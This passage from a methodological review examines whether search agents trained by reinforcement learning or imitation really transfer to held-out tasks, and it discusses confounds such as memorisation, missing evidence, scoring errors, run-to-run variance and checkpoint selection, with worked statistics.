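Sokoban and SciWorld preserved the most, and ALFWorld the least. Liu and colleagues relate this to how much information the agent has to read at each step and to the environment's planning complexity. They measure the information in characters and planning complexity by the length of an attempt, counting every failure as 50 steps.

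| Trained on | Characters per step | Average steps | Rank for preserving other skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 1 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 2 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 3 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 4 |

Realism did not help, since the abstract box puzzle did better than the simulated household. But many pairs of properties would fit a ranking of only four environments, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative.

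Their follow-up experiment is stronger because it changes one property directly. In about half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant text to what the agent read, such as a remark that the wall is blue. The average score outside the training environment rose in all six comparisons, by 1.2 to 5.3 points, but 14 of the 15 individual scores were still below the starting model's.

One of the study's results closely parallels CoinRun. Liu and colleagues trained two agents on ALFWorld, one that reasoned step by step before acting and one that did not. The agent without reasoning scored slightly higher on ALFWorld, 77.0% to 73.0%, but it scored only 0.8% on WebShop, where the other agent scored 15.2%. If the agents had been tested only on new ALFWorld tasks, the one that transferred worse would have ranked higher.

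### From a Wikipedia index to Google Search

Some researchers report wider transfer when the task stays closer to search. In *SAGE*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on 20,000 generated questions with the 2018 copy of Wikipedia. For testing, they replaced the Wikipedia index with Google Search and used three harder question sets. The agent still had a single search tool that returned three results per query.

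Xu and colleagues' 7B agent scored 24.0% on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, while a 7B agent trained on MuSiQue scored 15.6%. They describe the set as 103 questions, but the percentages in their table fit 96, which would mean 23 correct answers against 15. The 95% interval for that difference is about −3 to 20 percentage points. On BrowseComp the scores were 2.6% and 2.1%, a difference of one question. The MuSiQue agent scored higher on the search questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 8.0% to 7.0%.

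These comparisons are between agents trained on different questions. Xu and colleagues did not run the untrained model with Google Search, so the results show that the agents can use a new search engine but not how much of the gain from training remained after the change.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SearchGym*, changed the documents more radically. They trained agents on about 3,600 generated articles about fictional people and organisations, which no model could know beforehand, and tested them on real Wikipedia and the live web. The commands for searching and opening pages stayed the same. Their best 7B agent averaged 58.6% on the usual seven question-answering sets, compared with 56.6% for ASearcher, an agent trained on real documents. Training on invented documents therefore seems to work about as well as training on real ones.

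RAG scores 27.5% in the same table, but the 31-point gap is not a fair measure of the gain. A language model judged the new agents' answers, while five of the seven RAG scores are identical to the exact-match scores that Jin and colleagues published.

### From travel planning to question answering

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) changed the task, tools, documents and answer format all at once. Their agents learned to plan trips that met budgets and preferences, using six tools, including a flight search. The agents first imitated 1,198 successful attempts by a larger model, then trained by reinforcement learning on 1,000 generated requests. They were tested on the seven-dataset suite, with Wikipedia search as their only tool. The routine of reasoning, calling a tool and reading the result carried over from training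 to the test.

The rewards differed in how much partial credit they gave. The table shows average question-answering scores and, for the 7B model, the share of successful travel plans, all in percent.

| Training | Questions, 1.5B | Questions, 3B | Questions, 7B | Travel plans, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 11.5 | 30.7 | 41.9 | 19.7 |
| Then reward for every check passed | 24.3 | 31.6 | 36.7 | 62.8 |
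| Then reward for whole groups of checks | 25.6 | 34.2 | 42.9 | 58.9 |
| Then reward for complete success only | 21.8 | 31.6 | 38.7 | 60.9 |
| Then partial credit early, success only later | 16.9 | 35.0 | 41.1 | 57.0 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that complex tool-calling skills generalise to other domains, because their agents match or beat Search-R1, which was trained on question answering. For the 7B model, however, the whole effect came from imitation, before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then tripled the success rate on travel plans but changed the question-answering average by between −5.2 and +1.0 points, with the lowest average coming from the reward that produced the best travel planner.

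The smaller models gained more from reinforcement learning, and the 1.5B model gained the most, at 14.1 points. It had scored only 11.5 after imitation, and attempts with formatting errors earned no reward in training. Much of its gain may therefore come from learning to make valid tool calls, which helps in any task with tools.

Past some point, more training on travel also hurt question answering. Doubling the travel requests from 1,000 to 2,000 raised the 3B model's travel success from 49.9% to 50.8%, but its question-answering score fell from 35.0% to 32.2%.

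The effect of imitation is hard to measure. The 7B model's average before any training appears as 18.1%, but the underlying scores are identical to the closed-book scores in the Search-R1 paper. Imitation therefore appears to add 23.8 points partly because the trained agent could search and the untrained model could not. The same model averages 30.4% with RAG in that paper, which would reduce the gain to 11.5 points for imitation and repeated searching together. The comparison also uses the weaker of two 7B Search-R1 agents, which averages 38.5%. The other averages 43.1%, slightly more than any travel agent.

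### Two search tasks in training and four in testing

*KARL* (2026) gives the clearest comparison of a trained agent with its starting model. The software company Databricks trained the agent from GLM 4.5 Air, an open model, on generated questions for two tasks. In BrowseComp-Plus, the agent has to find the one person or thing that fits several clues, and in TREC-Biogen it writes a report from biomedical abstracts.

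The four held-out tasks change both the documents and the kind of answer. They cover financial reports (FinanceBench), software documentation (FreshStack), internal company notes (PMBench) and questions whose answer is a long list (QAMPARI). The search tool, the software around the agent and the scoring method stay the same. The scoring method checks each answer for a list of expected facts. The table shows the untrained model's score and the change after training on both training tasks or only one.

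| Test | Expected facts per answer | Untrained | Trained on both | TREC-Biogen only | BrowseComp-Plus only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 1.0 | 44.7 | +13.8 | −2.5 | +14.9 |
| TREC-Biogen | 7.1 | 66.0 | +14.2 | +19.0 | +2.0 |
| FinanceBench (held out) | 1.0 | 72.7 | +3.3 | −4.4 | +4.3 |
| FreshStack (held out) | 3.1 | 52.9 | +2.3 | +3.8 | −1.3 |
| PMBench (held out) | 10.5 | 33.4 | +2.3 | +4.1 | −1.0 |
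| QAMPARI (held out) | 14.7 | 45.9 | +1.9 | +4.9 | −1.8 |

Training on both tasks added an average of 14.0 points on the trained tasks and 2.5 on the held-out ones. Each held-out gain is small given the number of questions in its test (PMBench, for example, has only 57). But all four gains are positive, and they remained, averaging 3.5 points, when Databricks let both models combine 20 attempts per question. Some transfer therefore seems real, at about a sixth of the gain on the trained tasks.

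Databricks also concludes that training on varied search tasks generalises substantially better than training on one. The agent trained on varied tasks had an average held-out score of 53.7. This supports the conclusion when compared with the 51.3 of the agent trained only on BrowseComp-Plus, but hardly does when compared with the 53.3 of the agent trained only on TREC-Biogen.

Among the single-task agents, training on reports helped on the three held-out tests that expect several facts and hurt on the one that expects a single fact. Training on single answers did the reverse. An agent that had mainly learned how much to include in an answer would produce this pattern even if it searched no better. Training on both tasks avoids the trade-off, which is useful whatever the cause.

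Databricks also changed parts of the environment for the agent trained on BrowseComp-Plus. The agent had not become dependent on one retriever, since replacing it with another of similar quality barely changed the score (57.0% to 56.8%). It did rely on being able to summarise its own history when the history grew too long. When the researchers removed that step, the score fell to 38.9%, below the untrained model's 44.7%.

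### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

Researchers often explain transfer by the training method. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which was also the first stage of the travel agents' training. They trained models on an arithmetic card game and a street-navigation task, then changed the rules or appearance of each. Gains from reinforcement learning carried over to the new versions, but gains from supervised fine-tuning did not. The researchers still needed supervised training first to stabilise the model's output format, so their result concerns what reinforcement learning adds to imitation.

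Later work has shown that whether the slogan holds depends heavily on how researchers set up the supervised training. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary supervised training generalises as well as reinforcement learning, or better, when the data are suitable. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts the gap in models that process images and text, but tries to close it by filtering the training data.

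The length of training matters too. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 worked mathematics solutions and tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. One pass through the data raised its score from 44.1% to 46.8%, while eight passes, with the same number of updates, raised it to 63.3%. During the longer training, scores outside mathematics often fell before they recovered, so a researcher who stopped early would have concluded that supervised training does not transfer. Ren and colleagues did not train a model by reinforcement learning for comparison. They also found that the supervised models became more willing to answer harmful requests.

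Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reply most directly in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They point out that reinforcement learning usually generates many attempts per question, eight in their experiments, while the supervised model sees one correct solution. When they gave the supervised model as many attempts as reinforcement learning used, about 138,000 including incorrect ones, it did as well as the model trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks outside mathematics. It did better with a mixture of two data sources.

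But 90% of that best mixture came from a model that Hou and colleagues had already trained by reinforcement learning. Their result shows that imitation can transfer what a model learned by reinforcement learning, but not that supervised training would have achieved the same without it.

Some of the generalisation in this experiment may also be due to answer format. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the average over 12 other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Two tasks, MMLU-Pro and BBH, account for 5.7 of those 10 points. The untrained model scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro, about what guessing would give on a multiple-choice test with up to ten options. One of the supervised models scored 0.7%, so far below chance that the scorer probably could not parse many of its answers.

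Most of this evidence concerns mathematics and puzzles without search. The small Oracle Performance Gap under reinforcement learning is not useful evidence here either, because it compares models within a single dataset. The few results on agents are mixed. Training a 7B model to imitate travel plans was enough for it to answer questions well, which a method that only memorises could not achieve.

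Liu and colleagues found that a supervised warm-up before reinforcement learning helps agents keep their performance in other environments the warm-up covered, but makes performance drop more in those it left out. Reinforcement learning on Sokoban cut the WebShop score from 34.4 to 15.0 without the warm-up, but only from 38.3 to 34.0 with it. The warm-up did not include Sokoban, and reinforcement learning on ALFWorld raised the Sokoban score slightly without the warm-up (12.5 to 14.0) but lowered it with the warm-up (14.1 to 9.8). *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also describes the benefit of supervised training before reinforcement learning as conditional.

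*KARL* offers the best evidence that reinforcement learning has an advantage in search. Databricks trained a second version of the model to imitate the two single-task agents. With 15 combined attempts per question, this version averaged 59.6 on the held-out tasks, and the agent trained by reinforcement learning averaged 62.7. The untrained model reaches about 59.5 with 20 attempts, so imitation seems to have added nothing outside the trained tasks. However, the two versions were trained on different data, and each agent that the second version imitated had been trained on only one task. A fairer test would train the second version to imitate the agent trained on both tasks.

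## Controls that separate transfer from artefact

A simple model shows how far memory, missing documents, search ability and scoring can each move a test score. The model is illustrative, and its numbers do not describe any particular agent:

$$\text{score}=m\,[\,k+(1-k)\,r\,c\,]$$

Here k is the share of questions the agent answers from memory. Among the rest, r is the share whose evidence it can find in the collection, and c is its success rate when the evidence is there. The share of correct answers that the scorer accepts is m. Claiming that training improved search means claiming that it raised c.

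Under the model's assumptions, searching never makes an agent drop a correct answer it remembers, and the agent never guesses correctly without knowledge or evidence. Each question is either known or unknown, so an agent that knows one fact in a chain gains no advantage. The scorer never accepts a wrong answer and treats remembered and searched answers alike. Each term can also change while the others stay fixed.

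Suppose k = 0.30, r = 0.63, c = 0.40 and m = 0.90. The value of r is the share of training questions whose evidence Zhao and colleagues found in the usual Wikipedia copy. The score is 0.90 × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.63 × 0.40), or 42.9%. The table shows the score when one term changes at a time.

| Change | Score (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Better search: c from 0.40 to 0.60 | 50.8 | +7.9 |
| Better recall: k from 0.30 to 0.45 | 53.0 | +10.1 |
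| Complete documents: r from 0.63 to 1 | 52.2 | +9.3 |
| Perfect scorer: m from 0.90 to 1 | 47.6 | +4.8 |

The test can therefore understate or overstate gains in search. When the agent's success rate at searching rises by 20 points, the score rises by only 7.9, because the improvement counts only on questions that the agent can't answer from memory but can find evidence for. When recall improves and search does not, the score rises by 10.1. Someone comparing the two increases would conclude that the agent whose search had not improved had learned more about searching.

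### Running the agent without search

Closed-book runs like those in *LiveBrowseComp* can estimate k for both the starting model and the trained agent. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) ran eleven systems closed-book on 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus. The trained Search-R1 agent correctly answered 32% of the HotpotQA questions and none from BrowseComp-Plus. They conclude that researchers should not use HotpotQA to evaluate search agents without a closed-book baseline.

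A closed-book score is only a rough estimate of k. Search-R1 got 73% of HotpotQA's comparison questions right and 21% of its bridge questions. These percentages imply that half of its correct answers came from 44 comparison questions. Many of those have only two plausible answers, so some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses. The score can also underestimate k, because an agent trained to search has had little practice at answering without searching and gets no credit for knowing part of a chain.

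Some researchers remove test questions that models answer correctly in closed-book runs. For *RECON*, a benchmark of questions about long generated case files, Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi (2026) had three models try all 1,604 questions without the files, then removed the 190 (11.8%) that at least two models answered correctly. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) removed questions from seven search benchmarks if agents could answer them within three attempts without sending a query. Like Cai and colleagues' filter, this misses questions that an agent could answer from memory but searches for anyway. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds a set of hard cases and a prompt that forbids using knowledge beyond common sense, although a prompt can only discourage a model from using what it knows.

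Filters also go out of date. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark of questions about a document collection, excluded those that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 could answer from memory. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could answer some of the remaining questions from memory by the time the paper appeared.

Reinforcement learning can have the same effect as a newer model, so filtering with only the starting model can exaggerate the gain from training. In the example above, removing the 30% of questions that the starting model can answer closed-book lowers its score to 22.7%. If training then raises recall from 30% to 45% of the original questions, the trained agent can answer 21% of the remaining ones closed-book and scores 37.1%, so the false gain grows from 10.1 points to 14.4. Removing questions that either model can answer closed-book avoids this bias, though each model needs several attempts because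 a single failure may be due to chance.

### Removing evidence and supplying it

Another way to measure memory is to let the agent search but remove the evidence. This sets r to 0, so the score should fall to the closed-book level. Rousseau and colleagues replaced the search engine with a language model that wrote one document for each query. They controlled whether the document looked trustworthy, was relevant and had its facts right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers across both question sets. The closed-book column averages the two sets' separate scores.

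| System | Good documents | Closed-book | Only irrelevant documents | Only false documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, low reasoning effort | 71.0 | 31.5 | 31.2 | 29.0 |
| Search-R1 (7B) | 80.2 | 16.0 | 14.5 | 10.5 |
| AutoRefine (3B) | 67.4 | 13.0 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| SpiqaDR (3B) | 61.0 | 10.5 | 4.5 | 4.8 |

For GPT-5-mini and Search-R1, the scores with irrelevant documents are close to the closed-book scores, as the model predicts. False documents lowered Search-R1's score by a further 4 points, probably because they overrode some answers it remembered. The two smaller agents, SpiqaDR and AutoRefine, fell well below their closed-book scores even with irrelevant documents. In those runs, SpiqaDR declined to answer 38% of the time, and AutoRefine failed to produce a complete answer marker 62% of the time. A low score after removing the evidence therefore does not prove that the agent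 knew little.

A correct answer without evidence also doesn't prove that the agent remembered it. Xue, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories*, gave models parts of device logs and asked questions that those parts could not settle. They verified this by constructing two valid histories that shared the visible part but had different answers. Qwen3-32B still matched the reference answer in 87 of 203 cases and appropriately declined to answer in only seven. The answers depended on the particular log, so the model more likely guessed than remembered them.

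*DeepStress* also tests how agents handle poor search results. When every document was irrelevant, Search-R1 gave a wrong answer in 79% of runs and never declined to answer, while GPT-5-mini with low effort declined in 44%. This is unsurprising given Search-R1's training reward, which is 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing can raise the reward but never lower it. Obvious signs of an unreliable source also had little effect on Search-R1, which scored 79.0% when every document appeared to come from a disreputable site, almost the same as with good documents.

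Rousseau and colleagues ran an untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model in the same simulation. Search-R1 led it by 17 points with good documents (80% to 63%), but by an average of only 6 points across the three kinds of bad document (35% to 29%). The untrained model did slightly better, at 0.42 to 0.37, on a score that also gives credit for declining to answer when documents are bad. The gain measured with good documents therefore overstates how much training would help when search results are poor. The simulation is simpler than real search, with only one generated document per query, and it tests extreme cases that a user would seldom meet.

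Agents can fail even when the evidence is available, and supplying it directly shows why. Pagadala and colleagues put the page containing the answer at the top of an agent's first search results, but Qwen3.5 and Nemotron opened a decisive source in only 36–46% of attempts. Putting the decisive passage in the prompt, instead of a neutral one, raised accuracy by 51 points for Qwen3.5 and 22 for Nemotron. These experiments used only 25 or 26 questions, but the gains are large enough to be clear.

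In a larger comparison on 100 questions, the share of answer-bearing documents found rose 8.6 points when each search returned 20 results instead of five. Accuracy changed by 0.5 points, with an interval from −5.0 to 6.0. The term c therefore covers several skills, including choosing pages, reading them and stopping in time to answer. A rise in c doesn't show which of these improved.

*SynthWorlds* (2025) tests models on pairs of document collections with the same structure, one about real people and places and the other with invented names. The invented names prevent models from relying on prior knowledge but leave the evidence in place. The difference between a model's scores on the two versions estimates how much its prior knowledge helps. Models scored higher on the real version even when they could retrieve documents or were given the relevant pages.

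### Checking the questions and the scorer

Missing evidence can hide a gain, so researchers can check that every question is answerable from the collection, as Zhao and colleagues did when they repaired the Wikipedia copy. Even when an agent finds the marked documents, they may not support the answer. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) examined 51 questions from LongMemEval, a test of long conversations, that need several pieces of evidence. For eight of them, the marked evidence did not support the answer. In one case, the amounts added up to $850, but the answer key listed $5,850.

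*RECON* avoids this by generating the facts first and deriving each answer with a program. It uses a language model only to turn the facts into prose. Moharir and colleagues gave people the relevant evidence for 200 questions, and the majority answer matched the answer key on 173. A review of the other 27 found no errors in the key. But an agent can still be unable to answer an answerable question in practice if the retriever ranks the needed document too low. Answerability checks also don't show whether the agent used the documents or its memory.

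Scoring answers a second way tests whether the gain depends on how they are worded. In Pagadala and colleagues' experiments without search, two language-model judges agreed on 94.4% of the answers they both labelled. Simple string matching gave similar results. When a user insisted on a wrong answer, Nemotron's accuracy fell by 32.9 points when scored by the judge and 30.8 when scored by string matching.

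Two scorers can agree on a wrong result if the answer key they share contains an error or if the same formatting problem affects both. In the search experiments, Nemotron wrote 23 of its answer lines in bold, which the strict scorer rejected. With the decisive passage supplied, removing the bold markers raised its correct answers from 21 to 25 out of 51. The most direct way to check m is to have people read a sample of rejected answers from both the starting model and the trained agent, because m may differ between them.

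### Fresh and altered questions

New questions reduce the influence of both memory and overlap with the training set. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) generates 400 English and 400 Chinese questions from facts that emerged after models' training cutoffs, and replaces them as they become widely known. But new questions may be harder or cover less familiar topics, so a lower score does not by itself show that the old one was inflated, and the starting model has to answer the new questions too. Splitting an old test by its overlap with the training set, as Lewis and colleagues did, needs no new questions, but the resulting subsets may also differ in difficulty.

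*ProRetrieval* (You, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested its models on both generated and human-written queries. It trained Qwen3-4B to turn a request for a product or an email into a short program that combines database filters with searches by meaning. For each domain, it used 20,000 generated training queries, 3,000 generated test queries and another 300 written by people. The table shows the percentage of queries for which the top result was correct.

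| Training | Products, generated | Products, human-written | Email, generated | Email, human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 11.3 | 24.3 | 21.7 |
| Supervised | 68.0 | 68.3 | 89.1 | 87.3 |
| Then GRPO | 80.9 | 78.3 | 90.6 | 88.3 |
| Then DAPO | 80.8 | 79.3 | 90.9 | 88.3 |

GRPO raised the supervised model's score by 12.9 points on generated product queries and 10.0 on human-written ones. For email, DAPO added 1.8 points on generated queries and 1.0 on human-written ones. About three quarters of the product gain therefore carried over to human-written queries, although You et al. describe the improvement as fully preserved. With 300 queries, the 10-point gain has a margin of error of about 7 points if the scores are treated as independent, and the 1-point email gain amounts to three queries. The product result is still good evidence that the gain does not depend on the wording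 of generated queries. It does not show transfer to new documents or tools, because both stayed the same.

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), which introduced the Oracle Performance Gap, varied the distance between training and test questions. Chen and colleagues converted 44,785 mathematics problems into vectors that place similar texts close together. They trained models on 2,000 problems from the centre of one cluster. They then sorted the remaining problems into five bins by distance from the training set and tested the models on 80 problems from each bin. The table shows the gain over the starting model in percentage points.

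| Model | Closest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

They conclude that training on a narrow set of problems can harm performance on distant ones. The evidence for a decline with distance is fairly good. If distance made no difference, the five gains would fall in this order only once in 120 times, and both models show the same order. The evidence for harm is weaker, because the 2.50-point drop is only two problems out of 80. If the two models differed on one problem in ten, the margin of error in each bin would be about 7 points. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual formulas for margins of error are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred questions, so this figure is rough.

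Distance may also be a proxy for another difference between the bins, such as their difficulty or how much room they leave for improvement. The paper gives no starting scores for the bins. The training set was deliberately narrow, so the result is weaker evidence about agents trained on varied questions.

In another test, Chen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite problems to state a false rule, such as speed being time divided by distance. A model had to apply the stated rule to get credit. The trained 7B model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on the rewritten ones, and the 3B model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. In the examples Chen and colleagues describe, the models ignored the stated rule and used the familiar one.

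The size of the fall suggests that the models relied heavily on familiar rules, but not that reinforcement learning caused this, because the paper gives no score for the starting models on the rewritten problems. Training would have improved the 7B model's ability to follow new rules if the model had scored 30% beforehand, and reduced it if the model had scored 50%. The rewritten problems could also contain errors. Three doctoral students reviewed 50 of them and judged about 95% to be solvable, but they did not check whether Gemini's answers were correct.

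The equivalent test for a search agent would change a fact in the documents and check whether the agent answers from the documents or from memory. An agent that rejects a false claim is sometimes behaving well, so the prompt would have to state that the documents are authoritative.

### Paired comparisons and repeated training

When two agents answer the same questions, researchers can compare them question by question. If the agents differ on few questions, this gives a much more precise estimate of the gain than comparing their averages. Let g be the number of questions that only the trained agent answers correctly, b the number that only the starting model does, and n the total. Then

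$$\text{gain}=\frac{g-b}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{g+b}{n}-\left(\frac{g-b}{n}\right)^2\right]}$$

The same calculation works for one model under two conditions. Pagadala and colleagues gave Nemotron 523 questions together with the evidence, with and without a confident wrong answer earlier in the conversation. Adding the wrong answer turned 102 correct answers into incorrect ones and 18 incorrect answers into correct ones, a net change of −16.1 points. The formula gives a margin of error of 3.9 points, whereas treating the two scores as independent would give 5.7. Without pairing, they would have needed more than twice as many questions for the same precision.

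*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) was an early source for this method. In an example with 164 programming problems from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), the standard error of the difference between two models is about 6 points without pairing, 4 with it, and 1 to 2 if researchers also average several answers per problem. Questions that share a source document are not independent, so researchers should treat each group as a unit when they calculate the standard error. According to the review in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), typical evaluation software reports standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small.

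Pairing removes much of the noise from the choice of questions, but not the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated training with different random seeds and found that the variance between runs was about twice the sampling variance that papers usually report. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), most standard deviations across three runs were between 1 and 3 points, but one reached 6.9. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that most small gains from reinforcement learning would disappear if this variation were properly accounted for.

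Three training runs give only a rough estimate of the average score. If the standard deviation between runs is 2 points and researchers have to estimate it from those three runs, the 95% interval for the average extends 5 points either way. They can therefore confirm a gain of 10 points over the starting model but not one of 3. The starting model is fixed, so it adds no training variation. Comparing two training methods is harder because the results of both vary between runs.

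### Choosing a checkpoint

Researchers usually save an agent at several points during training and report one of these checkpoints. If they pick the one with the highest test score, they partly select for luck. The starting model has only one version and gets no such advantage, so the measured gain is too large.

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) compared the best checkpoint of each run with the checkpoint at a fixed point in training. Choosing the best raised the average score by 1.98 points for existing methods and 1.71 for the paper's own method. Not all of this gain is luck, because some agents get worse if trained for too long. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures the luck by choosing a checkpoint on half of the questions and comparing its gains on the two halves. Any extra gain on the half used for the choice is an artefact.

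In an experiment on training difficulty in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen and colleagues chose each model's checkpoint by its score on a balanced test set, then reported results on the same set. The five 7B models scored between 79.0% and 81.5%, and the starting model scored 79.0%. Choosing checkpoints this way can produce gains of up to 2.5 points by itself, so these results are little evidence that training helped.

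The GRPO checkpoint in *ProRetrieval* may also have been chosen using the test queries. Performance peaked at step 300 and dropped sharply by step 1,200, so the choice of checkpoint mattered. The reported peak of 80.9% is also the final score on the generated test queries, and the paper describes no separate validation queries for reinforcement learning. If so, the selection could have inflated that score, which would explain part of the fall to 78.3% on human-written queries.

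Researchers should choose which version of an agent to score by using validation questions that are separate from the benchmark. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) did this for agents that work in a computer terminal, applying the same selection rule to every method and keeping the benchmark for the final scores. When there are too few questions for a separate set, researchers can split them randomly in half, choose on one half, score on the other and repeat with many splits, as *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) did. For a claim about out-of-distribution generalisation, the validation questions should come from the training source, because choosing with questions from the test dataset would tune the agent to the distribution that is supposed to be new.

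### When a published test split is informative

A published test split can provide good evidence of transfer in search ability under these conditions:

- **The starting model takes the same test.** It needs the same prompt, tools, documents and limit on turns, because otherwise the gain includes the effect of those differences.
- **Closed-book scores change little with training.** If they rise, better recall may explain the gain.
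- **The collection contains the evidence for nearly every question.** Missing evidence hides real improvements and rewards guessing.
- **The gain is similar under a strict and a lenient scorer.** A gain that appears only under exact match probably comes from the form of the answers.
- **The split differs from training in the way the claim requires.** New questions about the same documents cannot support a claim about new documents or tools.
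- **The gain is large compared with the error.** If two agents differ on one question in five, the margin of error is about 8 points with 125 questions and 2 points with 2,400, before allowing for variation between training runs.
- **The researchers made no choices using the split.** Once they have used it to select a checkpoint, prompt or training setting, its score is partly a result of that selection.
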